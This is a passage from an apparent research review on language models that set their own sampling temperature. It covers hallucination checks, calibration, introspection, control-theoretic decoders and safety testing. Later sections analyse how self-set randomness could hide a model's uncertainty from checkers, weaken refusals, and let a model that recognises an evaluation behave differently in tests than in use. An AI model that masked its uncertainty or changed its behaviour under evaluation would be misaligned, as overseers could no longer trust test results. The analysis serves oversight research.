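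Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all give the same wrong answer, regardless of wording. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than the smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

Roig (2026), of the company Kamiwaza AI, ran the largest test of temperature and fabrication in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* Roig gave 35 open-weight models long documents and asked about their contents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions were about things the documents never mention, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, but one of the higher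 temperatures gave the least fabrication in 53%.

Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but the evidence is weak. Three of the four settings counted as higher, so one of them would show the least fabrication about 75% of the time even if temperature made no difference. The effects were also mostly small. With the shortest documents, overall accuracy typically differed by about 2 points between a model's best and worst temperatures, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models. Temperature 0 had a clearer disadvantage with longer documents, where it made models much more likely to repeat themselves endlessly.

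A policy that chose the temperature well could make a model somewhat more accurate. The best evidence comes from the AutoDeco preprint by Wang and colleagues, which reports results on GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning and knowledge. Llama-Nemotron-8B scored 51.0% with greedy decoding and 44.9% at temperature 1, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 37.9% with greedy decoding and 47.4% at temperature 1. With AutoDeco, Llama-Nemotron-8B scored 50.5%, slightly below its better fixed setting, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 48.9%, above its better one.

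### When agreement stops being evidence

Many checks for hallucination ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a sign that it doesn't know. Self-consistency takes the most common answer and can use its share of the samples as a measure of confidence. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates how widely the samples spread across the groups. Both depend on the temperature of the samples. For the model that is split 60 to 40, the results would be:

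| Temperature | Samples giving the first answer | Chance that ten samples all agree | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.5% | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 29% | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 84% | 0.12 |

The model has no more knowledge in the last row than in the first, but a check would rate it as nearly certain. A top-p cutoff can make this worse. At temperature 0.2 and top-p 0.85, the decoder would exclude the second answer and all the samples would agree. (The example assumes that a single token decides the answer.)

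Experiments at fixed temperatures show the same tendency. *HACK* (2025) used semantic entropy to measure certainty and found that more of the Mistral models' hallucinations counted as certain at temperature 0.5 than at 1. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), raising the temperature generally reduced the share of questions on which all the samples agreed.

More disagreement doesn't always make a check better. *From Tokens to Semantics* found no consistent improvement in detecting hallucinations at higher temperatures, because some of the added variation had nothing to do with whether the model knew the answer. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that a lower temperature can work better. They measured how often semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was higher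 for a wrong answer than for a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the score was 0.834 at temperature 0.5 and 0.766 at temperature 1.

But these experiments used the same temperature for every question, which lets a checker learn how much agreement to expect from a model that knows the answer. A model that sets its own temperature could change it from one question to the next. If the model is split 60 to 40 between two answers at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.2 would make the split about 88 to 12. The checker could not distinguish this from a question where the model is split 88 to 12 at temperature 1, so it could not tell which question the model was less sure about.

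How much this matters depends on the policy. Introspective LLM never sets the temperature below 0.6, and at 0.6 a 60 to 40 split becomes only 66 to 34. A policy that can approach greedy decoding could hide the split completely. If it did so only when the model was already confident, the check might still rank questions correctly. The most misleading policy would lower the temperature for every factual answer, including those the model was unsure about.

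### Would logs or raw logits correct the check?

Knowing the temperature would let a checker undo part of the distortion. In the two-answer example, sampling at temperature *T* raises the original ratio between the answers to the power 1/*T*, so raising the observed ratio to the power *T* recovers the original. At temperature 0.2, the first answer is about 7.6 times as common as the second. Since 7.6 to the power 0.2 is about 1.5, the original split was 60 to 40.

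This correction works only if the samples include both answers. At temperature 0.1, ten samples usually contain only one. A checker who knew the temperature from a log could tell that the samples' agreement means little, but couldn't learn the missing answer from the log. If a cutoff had excluded that answer, drawing more samples wouldn't help either.

Raw logits contain more information. If the answer is a single token, they give the 60 to 40 split without resampling. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that the probabilities modern software returns can be separate from those it uses for sampling, so a check based on them can remain stable at low temperatures. For longer answers, the logits show how likely each token of the sampled text was, but not what would have followed a different opening.

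The best correction is therefore to resample at a temperature the checker chooses. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) follows the usual method of drawing the tested answer at temperature 0.1 and the comparison samples at 1. But checkers cannot always choose the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of 205 models offer no temperature control.

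Raw logits also become harder to interpret when developers train the temperature policy and the language model together. Training could widen the gaps between logits and raise the temperature to compensate, so the probabilities at temperature 1 would no longer be a natural measure of the model's confidence. AutoDeco avoids this problem because its training leaves the language model unchanged.

None of these corrections would catch an error the model makes confidently at every reasonable temperature. In tests by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at separating right answers from errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 when the errors were self-consistent, meaning they stayed the same across samples. A second model can help, since different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions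 where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues improved detection by also using the second model's hidden states as it read the answer.

### Training a temperature to show the right confidence

A learned temperature can also make a model's confidence more accurate. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can make their calibration worse.

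In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the damage to calibration caused by training on human preferences. They added a head that predicts a temperature for each token, much as AutoDeco's does. Training raised the probability of the model's top-ranked token when that token was correct, and pushed the model towards giving all tokens equal probability when it was wrong.

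The table below shows the expected calibration error for Llama-2-7b-Chat. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so an error of 0.3 means an average gap of 30 percentage points.

| Test | No correction | One temperature for all tokens | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
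| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

Accuracy stayed the same on all three tests because Xie and colleagues changed only the confidence attached to text that the original model had already sampled. Self-set decoding changes the sampling itself, and the best temperature for sampling may not be the best for showing confidence. If the model with a 60 to 40 split is well calibrated, temperature 1 shows the right confidence, while greedy decoding gives the most correct answers. A developer who wanted both would need one temperature for sampling the answer and another for reporting confidence.

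The training method matters too. Xie and colleagues warn that learning adaptive temperatures with an ordinary cross-entropy loss can make a model more confident when it is wrong. AutoDeco uses this loss but ignores many easy tokens during training, which pushes its temperatures up. Its benchmarks measure accuracy rather than calibration, so we don't know which effect is stronger. Introspective LLM's training rewards only correct answers, so it doesn't directly reward the model for keeping a spread of answers that reflects its uncertainty.

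Later work casts doubt on whether each token needs its own temperature. Lamb and colleagues tested three newer models on short factual questions and found that a single tuned temperature generally gave better-calibrated confidence in the meaning of an answer than adaptive scaling did. They argue that the adaptive head fits filler words too closely, which are common but say little about whether an answer is right. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) found a similar result when a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. Ideal temperatures for each token would have helped considerably, but the trained heads did no better than one global temperature. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) instead adjusts the model and its calibration together, using one objective to reduce overconfidence and another to preserve task performance.

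### Can a model tell what temperature it runs at?

People could ask a model about its temperature setting, but an ordinary model is not told the value and can only infer it from its text or internal state.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and correctly answered "low", because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote a much stranger sentence and correctly answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan chose these examples and did not measure how often the model was right.

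They count such answers as a minimal form of introspection. By their definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. Here the temperature affects the style of the text, and the model judges the temperature from that style. They contrast this with Gemini's false claim to have read its own poem aloud several times, which they think imitated how human writers describe their work.

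*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too weak. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. You could correctly report a fever, but only by reading a thermometer that anyone else could read. The paper argues that introspection must give a model more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

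They then tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for "factual", "crazy" or unspecified sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged other models' temperatures.

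The first experiment is strong evidence that these reports were unreliable. The second is weaker evidence about introspection, because accuracy was no better than chance in either case. The task may have been too hard for these models, which Song and colleagues tested in June 2025. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) later described the outside model as able to infer the temperature, but the accuracy Song and colleagues reported doesn't support this.

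Both sides agree that the model in the elephant example bases its guess on its own text, but they disagree about whether to call that introspection. The stricter definition is more useful for checking a model's honesty, because an overseer learns nothing new from a guess that any reader could make.

A model may have internal information about its temperature that a reader of the text lacks. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B internally represents how unlikely the latest token was according to its own predictions. Lower temperatures produce fewer unlikely tokens, so a long run of expected ones suggests a low temperature. The entropy of the model's output also fell over the course of a text at low temperatures and rose at a high one, even in the version without chat training.

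It is unclear whether a model could use this information in a report. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked the model whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer, but they did not ask about temperature. The model could often tell, but by a different mechanism, which compared the answer with what it had been about to write.

A model that sets its own temperature would not necessarily report it reliably. AutoDeco sends its predicted temperature to the decoder but never feeds it back to the language model. The value also changes with every token, so a question about "the temperature" has no single answer. With ThermoAsk, the model can read its requested temperature in the transcript, so a correct report would show only that it had read the text accurately.

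If AutoDeco's language model reported its sampling settings incorrectly, that would not by itself show deception. The model has not been trained to report these settings, so a wrong answer would most likely be a bad guess. To establish deception, researchers would need evidence that the model had the correct value available internally and gave a different one to mislead.

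## What does control theory say about a system that tunes its own randomness?

A model may be able to regulate its sampling temperature without being able to report it, just as a thermostat regulates a room. Control theory, the mathematics of steering changing systems, describes such devices and can predict whether a decoder that adjusts its own temperature will settle or swing more and more widely. But its guarantees cover only the quantities in its equations, which for most of the decoders below are entropy and closely related measures. A decoder can therefore keep entropy exactly on target and still make refusals less reliable.

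### Measure, compare, correct

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target, and makes a correction based on the difference, which engineers call the error. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when it measures 17. The correction has to reduce the error; a thermostat wired backwards would increase it by heating a room that was already too warm.

Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, applied this idea to text generation. Their controller measures the surprise of each token, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits. Mirostat adjusts top-k instead of temperature. It keeps an internal limit *μ*, which starts at twice the target surprise, and updates it after every token:

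$$\mu_{\text{next}} = \mu - \eta\,(S - \tau)$$

Here *S* is the surprise of the latest token, *τ* is the target surprise, and the gain *η* sets the strength of the correction. If the target is 3 bits, the gain is 0.1, and the decoder draws a token with a surprise of 5 bits, the limit falls from 6 to 5.8 bits. With typical word frequencies, the decoder then keeps about 7 candidate tokens instead of 8.

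In tests on GPT-2, small fixed values of top-k or top-p made the text more and more predictable until it repeated itself, while large values made it increasingly incoherent. Mirostat avoided both problems and kept the average surprise close to its target, but only for targets up to about 5 bits, because GPT-2's text averaged about 5 bits with no tokens removed, and removing unlikely tokens can only lower the surprise.

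### Which way should the correction go?

Kiruluta (2026), in *Entropic-Time Inference*, adjusts the temperature itself, as part of a larger system that also decides where to spend computing power. The rule is

$$T_{\text{next}} = \text{clip}\left(T \cdot e^{\eta (H - H^*)},\ T_{\min},\ T_{\max}\right)$$

where *H* is the measured entropy, *H\** is the target, and "clip" keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. Suppose the temperature is 0.8, the entropy is 3 bits and the target is 2. With a gain of −0.2, the next temperature is 0.65, which reduces the entropy. With a gain of +0.2, it is 0.98, which increases the entropy further.

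The table continues the example for one more token, under the assumption that each 0.1 increase in temperature adds half a bit of entropy. Entropy therefore meets the target at a temperature of 0.6.

| | Temperature, gain −0.2 | Entropy | Temperature, gain +0.2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| After one update | 0.65 | 2.27 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| After two updates | 0.62 | 2.10 | 1.42 | 6.12 |

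Kiruluta's paper specifies a positive gain, which makes the update rule unstable. This must be a mistake, because the text describes a stabilising rule under which "high-entropy regimes are driven toward commitment". The stability proof has a matching sign error. Near the target, each update multiplies the temperature error by 1 + *ηT\**(d*H*/d*T*), where *T\** is the temperature that gives the target entropy, but the proof has a minus sign in place of the plus. An appendix derives stability by assuming that entropy falls as temperature rises, but for fixed logits entropy rises with temperature. Using a negative gain, or replacing *H* − *H\** with *H\** − *H*, fixes the rule.

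Kiruluta reports that temperature control alone reduced the variance of entropy by 15 to 20% without a significant loss of quality. This suggests that the software used the correct sign, although a temperature stuck at its minimum would also reduce the variance.

A gain with the right sign still fails if it makes the correction too strong. In the example, a gain of −0.8 would take the temperature from 0.8 to 0.36 and then to 0.94, further from the target each time. Any gain more negative than about −0.67 has this effect.

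Developers can also control entropy during training. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how strongly a model learns from successful and unsuccessful answers. Learning from successes lowers entropy and learning from failures raises it, so the controller gives successes more weight when entropy is above the target. It also adds up past deviations from the target, so a small but persistent deviation eventually produces a large correction. The simplified version changes the weights only for tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 95%, which would include the opening refusal token in the two-token example. If the training data contained refusals and entropy was too low, the controller would weaken the reward for a confident, correct refusal.

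### Steady entropy, weaker refusals

Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens have which probabilities. If a model has an 89% probability of refusing and an 11% probability of complying, the entropy is 0.5 bits, and it stays the same if the two probabilities are swapped. A controller that measures only entropy therefore can't distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that usually complies. Basu and colleagues describe Mirostat as "purely statistical", in contrast to methods that control what a text is about.

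An entropy target can also weaken a refusal directly. In the two-token example, the entropy at temperature 1 is 0.13 bits. With a target of 0.5 bits, a controller that worked perfectly would raise the temperature to about 1.9, increasing the probability of compliance from 1.8% to 11%. A fixed target suits prose, where too little variety leads to repetition, but the best entropy for the opening of a firm refusal is close to zero.

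The controller also needs an accurate measurement of entropy. Kiruluta's robustness result assumes that the measurement error stays within a known bound, in which case the temperature settles near its ideal value. But Kiruluta warns that an overconfident model produces misleadingly low entropy.

A simpler fault, measuring entropy from the wrong probabilities, could break the feedback altogether. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* notes that the probabilities software returns may not be the ones it samples from. If the returned probabilities leave out the temperature, lowering the temperature has no direct effect on the measured entropy. A controller that measured 3 bits of entropy against a target of 2 could then keep lowering the temperature until it reached the minimum.

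### One budget for a whole text

Mirostat and Kiruluta's rule correct the settings token by token. Sima, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online Temperature Sampling*, instead set one limit for the whole text. They maximise the total entropy of the sampling distributions while keeping the text plausible under the original model. They measure plausibility by cross-entropy, the average surprise of the sampled tokens under the model's unmodified probabilities. The total surprise of a text of *n* tokens may not exceed *γn*, where *γ* is the average allowed per token.

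If the goal is variety within a plausibility budget, a decoder that knew all the probabilities in advance would do best with a single temperature for every token. A given gain in entropy should use the same amount of the budget at every token, and the temperature sets that amount, so varying it from token to token would be a mistake. This argument holds only for that goal, and doesn't apply to policies that learn from correct answers.

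A real decoder has no access to later probabilities, so it must estimate the best temperature from the text so far. At each token, Sima and colleagues' method, Entropic Online Sampling (EOS), calculates the single temperature that would have used the budget exactly up to that point. Its loss of entropy compared with perfect foresight is at most proportional to *R* log *n*, where *R* measures how unevenly the ideal solution uses its budget over the text. They also prove that any method that never exceeds the budget must lose an amount proportional to *R* on some texts, so EOS is close to the best possible.

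The proofs assume that sampled tokens don't affect later probabilities, which is false for a language model. Sima and colleagues therefore tested EOS in ordinary generation, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct answering 200 questions in 1,024 tokens each. EOS exceeded its budget of 0.9 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), averaging 1.01. A version with a tighter internal budget corrected the average. EOS also produced less repetition than top-p sampling at 0.95. At nearly the same cross-entropy, 2.0% of its 16-word blocks were near-repeats, compared with 3.4% for top-p.

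None of these tests measured refusals, but the method's first step suggests a problem. At the first token, EOS can apply its budget only to that token. In the two-token example with a budget of 0.9 nats, it would set the temperature to about 3.2, raising the probability of compliance from 1.8% to 22%. In a real vocabulary, some of that probability would go to other tokens. Even so, EOS raises the temperature most when the opening token is highly predictable, as it is in a firm refusal.

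### Following a rule or changing it

In all these methods, people choose the rule and the target, and the decoder only applies them. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, use the difference between applying a rule and changing it to separate autonomy from agency. An autonomous system acts without outside help under a fixed rule, while a system with agency can change parts of its rule as it runs. A self-driving car with a fixed steering rule would be fully autonomous but have no agency in this sense.

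Eslami and Yu distinguish five levels, each including the abilities of the ones before it. They do not discuss token sampling, so the right-hand column below extends their scheme.

| Level | What the system can change while running | Possible counterpart in decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A fixed temperature, or AutoDeco if its heads count as part of a fixed rule |
| 2 | Its memory and internal parameters | AutoDeco, if temperature counts as a parameter |
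| 3 | Which of several existing strategies or tools it uses | Su and colleagues' choice of a decoding method for each prompt, or ThermoAsk |
| 4 | How its components are connected | A model that could bypass its own cutoff |
| 5 | Its goals and overall design | A model that chose its own entropy target |

AutoDeco could fit either of two levels because its temperature changes at every token, but the heads that calculate it stay the same after training. Under Eslami and Yu's definition, it seems to have autonomy over its randomness but not agency, because the same text always produces the same temperature, so the rule that maps text to token probabilities never changes. No system in the literature that sets its own decoding parameters reaches the last two levels.

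### Stable parts can be unstable together

Eslami and Yu's main result concerns systems that adjust their parameters and also switch between strategies. Each mechanism can be stable alone, and the combination can still be unstable. They prove that the system settles if the average time between switches, *τ*, satisfies

$$\tau > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - L\rho}$$

and *γ* is larger than *Lρ*. Here *γ* is the rate at which a measure of the system's deviation shrinks between switches (not the budget of the same name above), and *ν* is the largest factor by which a single switch can increase that measure. The speed of adaptation is at most *ρ*, and *L* describes how strongly adaptation interferes with recovery.

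A switch can set the system back, so the system needs time to recover before the next one. In one of the paper's examples, *γ* is 0.609 per second and *ν* is 2.2, so the system needs 1.30 seconds between switches without adaptation. With *L* at 0.8, an adaptation speed of 0.15 raises this to 1.61 seconds, and a speed of 0.5 raises it to 3.77. At adaptation speeds above about 0.76, the theorem gives no guarantee, however rarely the system switches.

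In simulations without delay or adaptation, a system with two strategies, each stable by itself, became unstable when switches were less than roughly 1.2 to 1.35 seconds apart, close to the predicted 1.30. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) also makes the general point that switching between stable systems can cause instability.

A second simulation combines adaptation, switching and delay. With slow adaptation, 4 seconds between switches and a short delay, the system had a stability margin of +0.217 and settled. With much faster adaptation, 0.4 seconds between switches and a longer delay, the margin was −4.662 and the system diverged. This is weak evidence for the interaction between adaptation and switching, because all three conditions changed at once. The adapting parameter is also missing from the published equation for the system's motion, so as written it couldn't have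 affected the outcome. The proof is better evidence for the interaction.

Applying the theorem to a language model would require values for *γ*, *L* and *ν*, which Eslami and Yu acknowledge may be hard to establish. They also leave out ambiguity in language. Limits on temperature would keep it from growing indefinitely, so instability would more likely appear as swings between repetitive and incoherent text. The closest observation from models that set their own decoding parameters is that Introspective LLM, by Zhou and colleagues, became less accurate when it had to draw a new temperature for every token. This fits the advice to switch less often but has other possible explanations.

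### Randomness as a way to learn

One reason for a controller to use randomness, even if it makes behaviour less reliable, is to learn about the system it controls. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) summarises the idea of dual control, which the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced in 1960. A controller facing an uncertain system has to steer it towards the goal and also disturb it enough to find out how it responds. If the controller's actions can't reduce future uncertainty, such disturbances are worthless, and it can act on its best current estimate.

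*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a controller that adjusts its own randomness, for a system whose response to the controls is partly unknown. Even the direction in which an input pushes the system may be unknown. Any predictable input could then make things worse, whereas a random one reveals the direction. In the paper's simulation, the controller does nothing for three steps because experimenting isn't worthwhile in the system's current state. It then randomises its input for one step, quickly learns the unknown values, and stops using randomness once it has enough data.

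Reinforcement learning uses randomness in a similar way, because varied answers reveal which approaches succeed. After training, a language model's weights are usually frozen, so the model learns nothing lasting from a random token. It might still learn within a conversation, for example by trying an unusual command and reading the result. But complying with a harmful request at random wouldn't normally provide evidence of whether the model should have refused. Dual control therefore gives a good reason for randomness in training but little reason for it at the start of a refusal.

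### Randomness under a limit

Randomness can also help a system that has nothing left to learn. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) describes constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cost within a limit. Suppose a risky action earns 10 points and causes one violation, a safe action earns 4 points and causes none, and the limit is an average of 0.1 violations. An agent that always makes the same choice must take the safe action, so it earns 4. An agent that takes the risky action 10% of the time and the safe action otherwise averages 4.6 points and still meets the limit.

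Such a policy needs very little randomness. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a proof that, under standard conditions and with one constraint, the agent needs to choose randomly in at most one situation, and only between two actions. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) gives a similar bound that grows with the number of constraints. People may prefer to avoid randomness even where it is optimal, which is common in medical decisions according to *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022). In most of that paper's tests, requiring a fixed choice barely reduced performance, although some policies became substantially worse.

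A limit on the average rate of harmful compliance still permits some harmful compliance. If developers allowed a model to comply with 2% of harmful requests, and compliance earned more reward, the highest-reward policy would comply with the full 2%. An attacker who could repeat a request 100 times, with an independent 2% chance of success each time, would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

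Ganguly and Ghosh also consider a stricter requirement, that the agent meet the limit in every possible course of events, not just on average. In the example, randomness then brings no gain, because the risky action is never allowed and no mixture of safe actions can beat the best one. The stricter requirement is the better model for requests where a single harmful answer is unacceptable, and it provides no argument for random refusals.

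### Measuring safety instead of entropy

Control theory is more relevant to refusals when the controller measures safety directly. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats generation as a constrained decision process and adds a variable that tracks the safety constraint as the text grows. The method is designed to make the probability of safe output approach one, rather than only to make output safe on average. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and in the paper's experiments it produced safer answers than earlier methods of this kind.

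*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It trains a separate controller to predict when an agent is heading for an unsafe outcome and correct its action. In simulated driving, online shopping and assistant tasks, the controller worked better than systems that only flag and block unsafe output.

Both approaches replace the entropy target with a safety target, which is much harder to measure. A decoder can calculate entropy exactly from its probabilities, but no formula can determine whether an answer is harmful. Training the controller in *From Refusal to Recovery* requires a simulator that reliably identifies unsafe outcomes, and many tasks don't yet have one. The controller also follows one fixed definition of safety, so developers would have to retrain it if that definition changed.

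## Would self-set randomness make a model harder to oversee?

Self-set randomness would make a model somewhat harder to oversee, mainly because a setting that testers used to know and hold constant would change with the context. The company running the model can recover most of the lost information by recording the settings, but users and outside auditors usually see only the text, so they have fewer ways to check.

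### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with repeated attacks. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. It would take about three million trials without a failure to show that at most one use in a million fails.

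*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies a failure rate by the expected number of uses, and states that this assumes independent uses under fixed conditions. A model that sets its own temperature can still meet this assumption, even if the temperature varies, as long as the rule for choosing it stays the same and the test prompts are a fair sample of real ones.

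The bound becomes misleading if the settings in the test differ from those in use. In the two-token example with no cutoff, a model tested at temperature 0.5 complies 0.03% of the time, so it has a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it did, the testers would expect at most 1,000 failures in a million uses. At temperature 1, there would be about 18,000.

Testers also need to know the temperature to decide how many times to repeat each prompt, because Larsen found that single runs become less reliable as the temperature rises.

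### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from each prompt by measuring how likely it is to produce the unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model.

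Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it approximately follows

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where *c* and *k* are constants. The formula resembles the one for best-of-N jailbreaking, but it describes the most dangerous queries instead of the share of requests that an attacker breaks.

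For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, a fall of one third. If the value falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 4.6%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 13%. The method itself fits a line through the ten highest values in the test instead of using two points.

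When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size in their main misuse experiment, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The method worked for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and Jones and colleagues expect it to extend to billions of queries but haven't tested this. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which only approximates the probability that a model gives useful instructions for causing harm.

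The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. It also requires the same sampling rule in testing and in use, because an elicitation probability depends on how the decoder samples as well as on the query. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the settings change, but the two-token example gives some idea of the effect. If the tests ran at temperature 0.7 and the model ran at 1 in use, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 5.5% instead of 13%. This error is small compared with the method's usual errors. The difference would be much larger for a query with a 0.1% chance at temperature 1, which is about 19 times less likely at 0.7.

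A model that sets its own randomness could cause a less predictable error by using different settings for different queries. Testers might then learn little from the ten most dangerous test queries about the most dangerous ones in use. They can avoid part of this problem by letting the model use its own decoding rule during the test instead of fixing the temperature at 0 or 1, as many tests do. They would also have to change the one-pass calculation. With AutoDeco, they would apply the predicted temperature and cutoff at each token before multiplying the probabilities. With a policy that draws temperatures at random, they would average over the possible draws.

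Newer methods for estimating rare failures also depend on the sampling rule. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference, which requires access to the model's weights. An accurate correction also requires the probability of each answer under the sampling settings actually in use. Simulating real traffic avoids some of these problems, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's version becomes uninformative when events are rare enough.

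### Could the settings differ between tests and real use?

Researchers have observed self-set temperatures changing with the context, but nobody appears to have compared them between safety tests and real use. They could differ even if the model isn't trying to evade a test. For example, Introspective LLM uses higher temperatures for harder mathematics problems, so it would use lower temperatures in a test with unusually easy questions than in real use.

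The more worrying possibility is that the model changes its settings because it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a signal of such recognition in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to find a direction in each model's internal state that separated the two situations. They then tested whether the same direction separated real conversations from prompts in an honesty test. It scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

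The honesty test and the real conversations also differ in topic and style, which may explain some of this result. The explanation matters less for oversight, because a temperature head could respond to any of these differences. But the signal may not reach the head. AutoDeco's heads use the final hidden state, whereas Heidari and colleagues found the best separation at different layers in different models. At the last token of the prompt, the separation score for Nemotron-49B was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in later ones.

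AutoDeco's heads also trained only on mathematics solutions, so nothing in their training would have taught them to distinguish tests from real use. A policy would be more likely to learn this if training rewarded different settings on prompts that look like tests. Test results could then overstate or understate the model's safety. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

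The models' answers rarely revealed the signal. A judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and its scores had little relation to the internal signal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned being tested at similar rates in safety evaluations and in real traffic, except in the jailbreak evaluation. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

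### How much can the text show?

The text contains some information about temperature, but too little to recover the setting at a particular token. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) estimates a single temperature for a whole text by finding the value at which the logits of the chosen tokens add up to the total expected from sampling at that temperature. For most models tested on 200-token texts they had generated, this estimate was close to the true value at moderate temperatures. It was systematically wrong at high temperatures, and also at low ones, where different settings often produce the same text.

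An auditor without the original model can sometimes estimate the temperature using a related model, but Mikhaylovskiy found that for some pairs of models, the estimates had almost no relation to the true temperature.

A single token gives very little evidence about the temperature it was sampled at. In the two-token example, the refusal token appears 98.2% of the time at temperature 1 and 88.1% at temperature 2. Seeing that token therefore raises the odds of temperature 1 over temperature 2 by a factor of only about 1.1. Estimating the temperature from the whole text wouldn't help much either, because a model could raise it for four tokens at the start of a refusal and barely change the average.

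### How much of the problem is new?

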